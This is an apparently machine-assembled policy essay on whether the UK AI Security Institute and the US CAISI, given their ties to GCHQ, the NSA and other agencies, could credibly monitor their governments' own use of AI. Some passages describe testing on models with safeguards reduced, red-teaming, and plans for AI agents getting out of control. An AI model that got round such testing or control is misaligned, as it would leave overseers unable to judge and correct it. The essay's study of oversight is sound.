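# Could AI security institutes tied to national-security agencies monitor their own governments' use of AI?

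## The two institutes and what monitoring state use of AI would require

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), are government bodies that test advanced AI models, often before release, to find out whether the models could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Both work with intelligence, defence and homeland-security agencies, which use AI themselves, mostly out of public view. The institutes have technical skill and some contact with the secret side of government, which makes them natural candidates to report on that use, but many people would not believe their reports because of that same contact.

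### The institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and described it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and linked it more closely to the Home Office, the interior ministry. Its listed research areas include cyber misuse, the strength of the safeguards that companies build into models, and how well people can control a model that does not behave as intended. It also studies how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy. In mid-2026 it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

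Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the science department. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then broke up that department, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told Parliament the institute would sit inside the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Cabinet Office also took over AI strategy and spreading AI through the civil service, so officials who test AI for danger now share a department with those who promote its use in government. Jade Leung is both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce that drives the government's AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete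 and Nate Burnikell, can address the prime minister in public, as they did in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The US centre also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice since. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. The House Science Committee (2026) describes NIST as a Commerce Department agency with a mission to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's remit, which includes leading unclassified evaluations of commercial systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assessing foreign systems for hidden malicious behaviour, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary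 regulation" by foreign governments.

CAISI is a small operation. Members of Congress noted in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that the centre received $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion, about 0.5 percent. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates the centre's working budget at about $15 million, including a loan from another government fund, and thinks it needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The administration requested $27 million for 2027.

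The centre's leadership has been unsettled too. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By early November, staff were reporting to the White House, and the centre had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

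Neither body is a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the UK institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to a model before release. The US centre also works through voluntary agreements with developers. Such arrangements are fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that 17 days passed before access returned.

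### Testing, secrecy and clearance

The institutes mainly produce model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers pick an ability that worries them, build tasks with checkable results, and run the model on those tasks. They usually try several set-ups, because the tools and instructions a model is given strongly affect how well it does. Then they read through what the model did. According to IFP, this can mean combing through hundreds of pages to see whether a model brute-forced an answer, or failed only because the question was broken.

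The UK AI Security Institute's cyber team builds practice networks for models to attack and sets them hacking puzzles, according to a job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. As part of this work, the institute compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with the best closed models. It found that the Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The data company Scale AI produced a test called DualChem through a partnership with the US centre. The test is meant to help agencies judge a model's chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

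This work produces knowledge about a model. An evaluation might establish that a system can pick one face out of a million, but not how often a police force used it to do that, whose face it was, or whether a judge approved. Those facts are in the force's logs and legal files.

The files are often secret as well. Governments classify information by the damage its release would do. Britain uses the levels official, secret and top secret, and the United States uses confidential, secret and top secret. Reading secret material normally requires a security clearance, official permission granted after background checks, and a reason to see that particular document. Under the UK institute's job advert, appointment is conditional on "SC" clearance, the British level for regular access to secret material, and applicants should normally have lived in the country for five years. The state grants the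 clearance and can withdraw it. Britain's vetting service is moving to a Cabinet Office agency, though the agency is to operate at arm's length.

Three agencies come up repeatedly in accounts of the institutes. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also decides which AI models count as having dangerous cyber abilities. GCHQ is the NSA's British counterpart. The National Cyber Security Centre is a part of GCHQ that deals openly with companies and the public. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* describes it as the country's national technical authority for cyber security.

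### Why anyone would want a monitor

Here, a monitor is a body that regularly collects and publishes findings on how a government's intelligence, military, border and police agencies use AI. It need not have the power to stop any of those uses.

The main argument for monitoring state use of AI is that AI could make governments less dependent on people's cooperation. Surveillance, policing and armed force have always taken many people, who can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. East Germany's secret police had roughly 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, plus well over 100,000 informants, to watch a population of 16 million. That October, commanders in Leipzig held back their forces from a crowd of about 70,000 demonstrators, and the regime fell within weeks. If software reads the intercepted messages and machines do the patrolling, a government needs far fewer people to cooperate. *AI-Enabled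 Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that replacing soldiers and officials with AI removes an unwritten check on government power.

The informal check may never have been worth much. East German informants did inform, and most people in most security services follow orders. Software can also leave a better record than a room of analysts, since a system can log every search it runs. But logging won't restrain an agency if nobody outside it reads the logs. A modest form of the argument still holds. As the informal check weakens, more depends on the formal ones, and those need someone who can read the logs and say publicly what is in them.

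That is far from what the institutes do now. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, told Parliament that the UK institute's role is to build an evidence base about AI risks "to inform government decision making". The Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, from model access to whistleblower protection, but none concerns the state's own use of AI. The US centre comes a little closer, because part of its money was for helping federal agencies adopt AI securely and effectively. That work concerns whether the government's systems function and resist attack. Nobody has asked the centre to assess whether the government should use those systems on a particular group of people.

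### Five conditions for credible reporting

No published standard covers a body that monitors a state's use of AI, so the test below draws on three standards for related kinds of oversight. The UN General Assembly endorsed the Paris Principles for national human-rights institutions in 1993. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reported on democratic oversight of security services in 2007. Martin Scheinin, then a UN special rapporteur, compiled good practices for overseeing intelligence agencies in 2010. The five conditions are a working test, and others might define them differently.

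1. A mandate that covers the state's own conduct. The Paris Principles call for "as broad a mandate as possible", laid down in a constitution or a statute. The legal form matters because a minister can rewrite a remit that a minister wrote. The US centre's remit changed in just this way in June 2025, when the commerce secretary turned it towards national-security risks and foreign developments.
2. Access to the facts. Scheinin's compilation asks for full and unhindered access to information, officials and installations, along with the power to open an investigation unprompted. Access that depends on the goodwill of the body under examination tends to run out when the questions get awkward.
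3. Freedom to publish. A human-rights institution under the Paris Principles may address the public directly. Nobody can apply that to intelligence work without limits, since some facts really would help an enemy. So the thing to look at is who has the last word on cuts, and whether the monitor may at least tell readers that a cut exists.
4. Protection from reprisal. This means fixed terms for the people in charge and a budget that ministers cannot quietly squeeze, both of which the Paris Principles ask for. In secret work it also has to mean some protection for clearances, and for officials who bring the monitor information.
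5. Trust from outsiders. The Paris Principles want members drawn from across society, with government departments present only as advisers. The Venice Commission also saw a subtler problem, that judges who handle security cases for years can come to see the world as the services do. An honest monitor can have this problem without knowing it.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. A body with excellent access but no freedom to publish is an internal adviser, perhaps a very good one. A campaign group can publish what it likes, but without access it usually has to guess how the government is using AI.

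### One number, five hurdles

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence agency uses an AI system to search a large store of phone, travel and bank records. A monitor wants to publish one sentence a year stating how many citizens' records the system searched and under what legal authority.

The monitor first needs the authority to ask how an agency uses AI. If its remit is to test commercial models for dangerous abilities, it can evaluate the model inside the agency's system and report that the model is good at linking phone numbers to names. But the agency can fairly refuse to disclose the yearly count, because that falls outside the remit. A remit over "government use of AI" may not help either if its text exempts intelligence agencies.

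If the law does cover them, the monitor needs the search logs and a definition of what it is counting. For example, an analyst might type one question, which the system breaks into 4,000 smaller searches that touch the records of 60,000 people, and then see twelve names. Depending on the definition, the count could be one search, 4,000 searches, 60,000 people or twelve people. The US intelligence director's office initially reported that the FBI made up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in 2021 under a single surveillance law. That figure fell to just under 3 million once the FBI stopped counting duplicates. A monitor that accepts an agency's total also accepts the agency's definition. To avoid this, it must be able to inspect the raw logs and match a sample of searches against the warrants or internal approvals behind them.

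The agency then objects to the monitor's draft, saying that an exact count would show adversaries how much it can process and that its legal interpretation is classified. The monitor can easily meet the first objection by publishing a range or by publishing a year late. The secret legal interpretation is much harder to work around, because a reader who learns that the system searched between 50,000 and 100,000 citizens, but not under what law, can't tell whether anything is wrong. If the agency has the final say, the published sentence will probably give the number and omit the legal authority. An outside arbiter, such as a judge, might keep both in. If the monitor loses, it can still report that it wanted to name the legal authority and could not, which would at least show Parliament where to look.

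Suppose an institute publishes a figure that embarrasses a minister. The lead investigator's clearance then comes up for review. The director's contract is not renewed, or the unit moves to another department, where it gets a smaller budget and new priorities. Each of these has an innocent explanation, which might even be true. A careful director who foresees all this softens the draft before publication, which leaves no trace and has a larger effect than any later reprisal.

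Trust is the easiest requirement to overlook, because people tend to believe bad news. When a government body reports that its own government broke the law, few people suspect it of leniency. A report of a small number and a sound legal basis is harder to believe. Sceptics will dismiss it if the monitor's staff came from the agency, can lose their clearances whenever the government chooses, and work close to the officials who bought the system. The agency will then have opened its logs without gaining their trust. Outsiders would want to see the counting rules, know who did the inspecting, and have someone they already trust, perhaps an opposition member of a parliamentary committee, able to check the work. These safeguards would be as useful to a government that is behaving well as to its critics.

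## The UK institute's ties to intelligence, defence and policing

The UK institute's ties to the security agencies began with its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 to bring AI researchers into the civil service. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. Most of the ties concern harm that criminals, hostile states or AI models themselves might do. A few relate more closely to the government's own use of AI, especially since the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026.

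### The 2023 advisory board

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced the first seven members of its advisory board in a September 2023 progress report. Three held senior national-security posts: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges; and the vice-chair, Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the government's AI safety summit. None of the seven came from a civil-liberties group or from the bodies that oversee the intelligence agencies.

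The taskforce explained that some of the risks it meant to study touched on national security. This is reasonable, because the people who know which steps in building a biological weapon are hard tend to work for governments, and a researcher who wants to test whether a chatbot helps with those steps has to ask them.

The board advised the taskforce. The progress report gives the board no power to approve tests or change findings, and it contains nothing on whether members shared secret threat information. Keast-Butler could influence what the taskforce studied, but that does not amount to GCHQ directing it.

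The taskforce received its instructions and money through ministers. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. Its spending went into the science department's published accounts, under the Treasury's normal controls. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had previously run the prime minister's domestic private office in Downing Street.

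The taskforce claimed to be independent of AI companies. It argued that model evaluations had to come from "a neutral third party", since the companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". It did not claim to be neutral about the government, and it could hardly have been, because its chair reported to the prime minister. But the objection to companies assessing their own AI applies equally to a state that does the same.

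### The 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government also named several of the security bodies that had advised the taskforce as working partners. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Laboratory for AI Security Research, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office.

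Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, runs Porton Down, where British scientists study chemical and biological weapons to defend against them. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that the institute's staff work closely with Dstl to assess the "dual-use" scientific abilities of AI models, meaning those that could help someone make either a medicine or a weapon. The two organisations clearly share expertise. They probably share secret threat information too, because it is hard to judge whether a model's answer would help a weapon-maker without knowing what weapon-makers lack. Kyle did not say whether the institute uses Dstl's laboratories or whether either side pays the other.

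The other two partners both have ties to GCHQ. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ. GCHQ is also a member of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government bodies, universities and companies that the government launched in 2024. The announcement was vaguer about both partners. It described the institute as "building on the expertise" of the cyber centre, which could mean anything from running tests together to occasional conversations.

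In his letter, Kyle told Onwurah that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers release them openly. The instruction was sensible and if anything widened the institute's work, but it also shows that a minister can tell the institute what to test and presumably what not to test. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) added that the institute's research would go to Britain's allies.

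Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". He told Parliament that the new name matched the priorities the team had always had, and Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. The 2023 advisory board partly supports their account. But in the same press release, the government announced a new team, promised a closer partnership with the security agencies, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the taskforce had brought in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to help develop social evaluations of AI models, so its interests had once been somewhat wider. The government's claim is strongest for the tests of chemical, biological and cyber dangers, which the institute still runs.

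Excluding bias and free speech matters little for an institute that tests whether a model can help with a nerve agent, but it would severely limit one that monitored the state's use of AI. Whether a face-recognition system misidentifies black people more often than white people is a question about bias, and whether people stop going to protests because the police film them is partly a question about free speech. Kyle assured Onwurah that his department was dealing with such matters outside the institute. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. He described neither as a check on the police or the intelligence agencies, and the government has since broken up the department.

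### The criminal misuse team

The Home Office is the most important partner here because many of the uses of AI that a monitor would most want to examine fall under it. It is responsible for policing policy in England and Wales and runs border and immigration control. The home secretary, who heads the department, answers to Parliament for MI5, the domestic security service.

The 2025 announcement set up a criminal misuse team inside the institute to work with the Home Office. The team tries to work out how criminals could use AI, then tests whether models would really help them, according to the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*. Some tests measure how far a model's fake images, audio or video could help an impersonator. In others, specialists pose as criminals to see what they can get out of a system. The team also analyses anonymised, openly available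 data on how people use AI for signs of misuse and ways of getting around safeguards. It planned to test consumer apps built on the big models too.

National-security officials and serious-crime experts in government "directly inform" this work, so the institute learns how criminals operate. In return, it provides evidence for policy. The institute does not describe giving police the names of suspects, who would be hard to identify from anonymised data.

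The tie has already influenced the law on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Making or possessing such images was a crime in every context, so a developer could not legally check whether its own model would produce them. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* describes a proposal to let a small number of authorised testers run that check under strict conditions. The technology secretary and the home secretary would choose the testers, which could be AI developers or charities. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks AI-generated abuse material, received 426 reports of it in 2025, up from 199 in 2024.

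The institute helped shape this legislation, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. It was then to work with the Home Office to consult companies, child-safety groups, academics and law enforcement on the detailed conditions, such as how to keep the images from leaking and how to protect the researchers who have to look at them. In December 2025, the institute and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, published a protocol for developers and hosting sites. Few people would object to this work, but it means that the institute and the Home Office design policy together, which is a closer relationship than exchanging information.

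The criminal misuse team's published work is all about crimes by other people, but the Home Office also uses AI. The UK government said in 2023 that an AI tool in the Child Abuse Image Database, which the Home Office developed with the police, grades the severity of images. The tool spares officers some distressing work, but a monitor would still want to know how often it grades images wrongly and whether a person checks the grades before they reach a court. The team's account of its work doesn't cover the database, police face recognition or immigration decisions, so the tie to the Home Office seems to give the institute no role in the department's own use of AI. The tie does give the institute a reason to stay on good terms with the department, because it relies on the department's experts.

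### Clearances and classified testing

Some of the institute's work may be classified testing, meaning model evaluation that uses secret information or facilities, or produces secret results. Most of the public evidence for this comes from job adverts.

Clearance requirements at the AI Security Institute vary by role, and some roles need no vetting, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. SC clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, while Developed Vetting, the level for regular access to top secret material, usually requires ten.

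The chemical and biological team's vetting requirements are at the upper end of the AI Security Institute's range. An advert for a *Research Scientist* on the team required Developed Vetting and made continued employment depend on keeping it, which in practice limited the job largely to UK nationals. The scientist would help decide which model abilities should count as raising the risk of an attack, and would scrutinise developers' own safety assessments. Another advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, called for SC clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting if the job later required it.

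This suggests that at least some staff see top secret material, though employers also ask for clearance as a precaution. The chemical and biological advert gave only "the sensitivity of our work" as the reason. The state could also end a cleared researcher's job without a disciplinary hearing by withdrawing the clearance. A cleared researcher who uses secret intelligence to set a danger threshold cannot fully explain the threshold to uncleared colleagues or the public, because secrecy law binds anyone who handles such material.

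The adverts and ministerial announcements do not state how many staff hold each clearance, whether any tests take place in secret facilities, or who decides that a result is too sensitive to publish. GCHQ's director sat on the 2023 board and its cyber centre is an acknowledged partner, but ministers have not said in these announcements whether GCHQ lends the institute staff, gives it secret reports on hostile states' use of AI, or sees findings before publication.

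Some of this silence is easy to defend. A list of the nerve-agent questions that a model answered correctly would be dangerous, and so would an account of which hacking methods the institute thinks nobody has noticed. The number of cleared staff is less obviously useful to an attacker. The rule on who can block a publication would hardly help an attacker, but it is the first thing outsiders would want to see when judging whether the institute could report honestly on the state.

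### Access that companies can withhold

Despite its connections inside government, the institute depends on private companies for access to the models it tests. This arrangement dates from 2023, when Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI promised the taskforce what it called "deep model access". Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 (Hansard, *AI Safety*, 2025). But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and giving it one would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out.

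In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London in October 2026, Narayan (2026), by then the AI minister with a cabinet seat, drew a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament's early laws against child labour achieved little, Narayan recalled, until the government created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with just four inspectors for thousands of mills. The institute has far more staff, including a hundred or more technical experts, but it has to be invited in, whereas the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills.

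The weakness of that position had shown only weeks earlier, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute. The stated aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The institute's access had therefore already been patchy.

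The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that testing was under way. The models included Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026).

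A monitor of state use of AI would face a version of the same problem. The model that an intelligence agency runs may differ from the commercial version, because the company has adapted it or the agency has connected it to secret databases. To test the agency's version, the institute would need the agency's agreement and perhaps the company's. If the company is American, the US government might also take an interest. But this access should be easier to secure in one respect than access to unreleased commercial models, because the British government is the customer. It could write a right of inspection into the contract, so the institute would not have to rely on anyone's goodwill, at least for systems the government buys from now on.

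### The move to the Cabinet Office

Since its move in July 2026, the institute has received its budget and instructions from the centre of government. The Cabinet Office has traditionally housed the national security adviser's staff, including the post that Collins held when he joined the 2023 board. But the move mainly brought the institute closer to the prime minister and to the officials who promote AI in the public sector. It was not simply a transfer to the security side, since the same reorganisation sent cyber security policy to the enlarged culture department, as SC Magazine UK reported.

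The UK government says the purpose of the new AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to the similarly named 2023 team, includes unlocking AI's benefits for "public sector transformation". A body with that purpose wants government departments to use AI more, and to do so soon.

Jade Leung's career shows how close the two sides already were. Until the end of September 2026 she was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. As adviser she helped shape policy "across the public sector, national security and economic growth", according to the Cabinet Office. Narayan also credited her with securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine. She gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons and was to combine her current posts at the institute and the taskforce, announced that month, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

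A tie like this can get test results and advice to the prime minister very quickly, because the same person handles both. A prime minister deciding what to do about a dangerous model is better off with an adviser who has seen the tests than with one who has read a summary. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Leung's advisory work distorted an evaluation. But a monitor's senior staff might have to report on a government AI programme that they had recommended, and the institute's leadership is not set up to avoid that. The leadership does have some public voice of its own, since No 10 published de Zoete and Burnikell's letter, dated 29 November 2026, the next day.

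### Helping the state to use AI

The measures that Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 brought the institute closer to the government's own use of AI than any earlier measures had. The Cabinet Office, the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department issued the announcement jointly. Much of it concerned outside threats. Officials were to work out how to respond if an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, got out of control. Such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The institute and the cyber centre both have a part in this work, one of the few joint projects with an arm of GCHQ that the government has described publicly.

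The announcement also committed the government to using advanced AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems before attackers do. Two pilots had already helped identify and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses. Muncaster describes a series of internal hackathons in which officials used AI to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software. Narayan was to lead the expansion with the security minister, Dan Jarvis, and the cyber minister.

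This is state use of AI, but a fairly harmless kind. A program that searches a benefits website for security holes does not decide who receives benefits, and it does not need to monitor anyone. The announcement also does not credit the institute with the pilots. The only tasks it assigns to the institute by name are evaluating new models and helping to plan for incidents with agents. So the institute put its name to a programme that promotes the state's use of AI, but the government did not explain what, if anything, the institute contributed to that part.

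The institute's test results may be the more important link. An evaluation of how well a model breaks into computer networks helps the National Cyber Security Centre defend British hospitals. It would also help the rest of GCHQ, whose job includes hacking foreign targets, choose a model for attacking them. A test of how well a model spots patterns in huge collections of messages would be similarly useful. None of the announcements indicates that an agency has used the institute's results in this way, and none contains a rule against it. If it happened, the institute would be helping the state use AI without taking on any new task, and most of its researchers might never find out.

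The companies have a similar double relationship with the government. When Kyle renamed the institute in 2025, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its Claude assistant could help government agencies improve public services. A separate body, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated the agreement, so the institute was not buying from a company whose models it tests. But in the same press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the opportunity and promised to keep cooperating with the institute. A harsh finding about a Claude model could now embarrass both Anthropic and a government that had chosen to use the model.

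One of the October proposals could eventually let the institute see AI failures inside the state. The government intends to look at how organisations might identify and report, possibly through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, "near misses" in which an AI system almost caused serious harm. Its examples of essential services are hospitals and utilities, and it has not yet decided who would have to report or to whom. Extending the duty to police forces and the border authorities would, in principle, be a modest change. If the reports went to the institute, this would be the first of these measures to make the state's own mistakes with AI part of the institute's routine work.

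## The US centre's ties to the security agencies and the NSA's lead in testing

The UK institute works alongside Britain's security agencies but runs its own tests. Its American counterpart began in much the same way, chairing a taskforce with the agencies as partners. In June 2026, President Donald Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the lead in judging which AI models are dangerous hacking tools. Three days later he told the NSA and the other security agencies to use more AI.

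### The TRAINS Taskforce

The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the Defense Department sent the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the armed forces adopt AI. The Energy Department, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, brought ten of its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security sent the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. The National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency, also joined.

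The members were to test models together in radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". Most of these fields concern damage that a terrorist or a hostile state could do with a model's help. The military field is harder to classify, because a test of how well a model plans a drone attack would show the Pentagon what American forces could do with the model as well as what an enemy could. NIST said the purpose was to keep America ahead in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology, but it did not describe any particular military test.

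Each agency was to lend its specialists and equipment, and the members would build new test methods, carry out joint risk assessments and do red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. This helps such a small centre a great deal, because a national laboratory can supply both weapons specialists and the computers to run the tests. As chair, the centre brings the group together, but the announcement gives it no power to direct the other members, most of which are far larger.

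By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST did not name the newcomers, and the growth is hard to measure because the 2024 list mixes whole departments with agencies inside them. The taskforce's basis in policy is also rather weak. Its founders traced it to a national-security memorandum that President Joe Biden had just issued, and Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026 without mentioning the taskforce.

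### How a test works

In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives enough detail to follow a model through the testing process.

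Testing starts when a developer gives the centre access to a model, often before its public release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the centre the industry's main point of contact for such testing, so a company does not have to negotiate with each agency separately.

The developer often supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure the model's underlying ability. Companies train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers can learn very little from a refusal about what the model would do for someone who stole it or got around the safeguards.

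Evaluators from across government may then take part, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This probably means running the model on secured computers, where testers can ask secret questions or compare answers with real weapon designs. NIST did not say how many tests take place this way.

The findings go to the company, which can fix its product but is not obliged to, and to the government, which learns what the model can do and how American AI compares with foreign AI. NIST did not list informing the public as a purpose. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

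Chris Fall, then the centre's director, described all this as "independent, rigorous measurement science". The centre is independent of the companies but less so of the security agencies, whose staff may sit in on the tests and so get an early look at powerful models without their safeguards. The announcement mentions no limit on what an agency may do with what it learns.

The centre's remit is narrower than the agreements, because it leads only the unclassified evaluations. NIST says the centre is to "coordinate" with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence community in designing and running the rest. The centre can therefore take part in classified testing, but its remit does not put it in charge. In June 2026, Trump decided who would lead the classified testing of hacking ability.

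### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gives two tasks to the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the director of the NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the director of CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August, and were to consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy for the president), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (acting through the director of NIST). The order does not name the centre, whose only route into the process is this consultation.

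One of the officials' tasks was to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination, but must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials. This shorter list omits the commerce secretary and the director of NIST, the government's measurement laboratory. NIST may therefore comment on how the test works, but it has no guaranteed say in where the threshold is set.

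Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the NSA's director sets the threshold at 60, and a company's model solves 64. The company might hear only that its model is covered, because the government shares assessments with developers "as appropriate". It then could not check whether ten of the tasks relied on software flaws already described online, which would make the model seem more capable than it is. The centre has staff who look for this kind of mistake, and NIST could offer to lend them, but the order does not require anyone to accept the offer.

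The other task was a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model counts as covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and help choose those partners, who would use their early access to better secure critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter period would let companies comply without delaying their releases. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

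Companies can stay out of the framework but not the benchmark. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, complained: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no penalty to the label, which matters less than Koopman suggests if companies can ignore it. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a lawsuit over the framework. The bureau lifted its controls on 30 June. It did not issue the directive under Executive Order 14409, but the episode may make companies hesitate to turn down a voluntary request.

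The NSA's lead is limited to cyber abilities, the only ones the benchmark covers, so the order leaves the centre's work on chemical and biological weapons unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that developers can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds and does not define a covered frontier model. It compares such models to sensors and lasers, which have civilian and military uses and are already controlled by governments. On that view, a security agency is an obvious choice to judge the models.

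### The same agencies as users of AI

On 5 June Trump signed a companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It covers the use of AI by the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national-security role.

The memorandum mainly requires agencies to adopt AI quickly. They must make the best models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", and they had 120 days to rewrite their purchasing procedures so that they could buy quickly from several suppliers. Trump justified this by saying that earlier administrations had slowed adoption with needless bureaucracy and that rival states were using AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the policy as a way to give soldiers and intelligence officers the best tools while ensuring responsible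 use.

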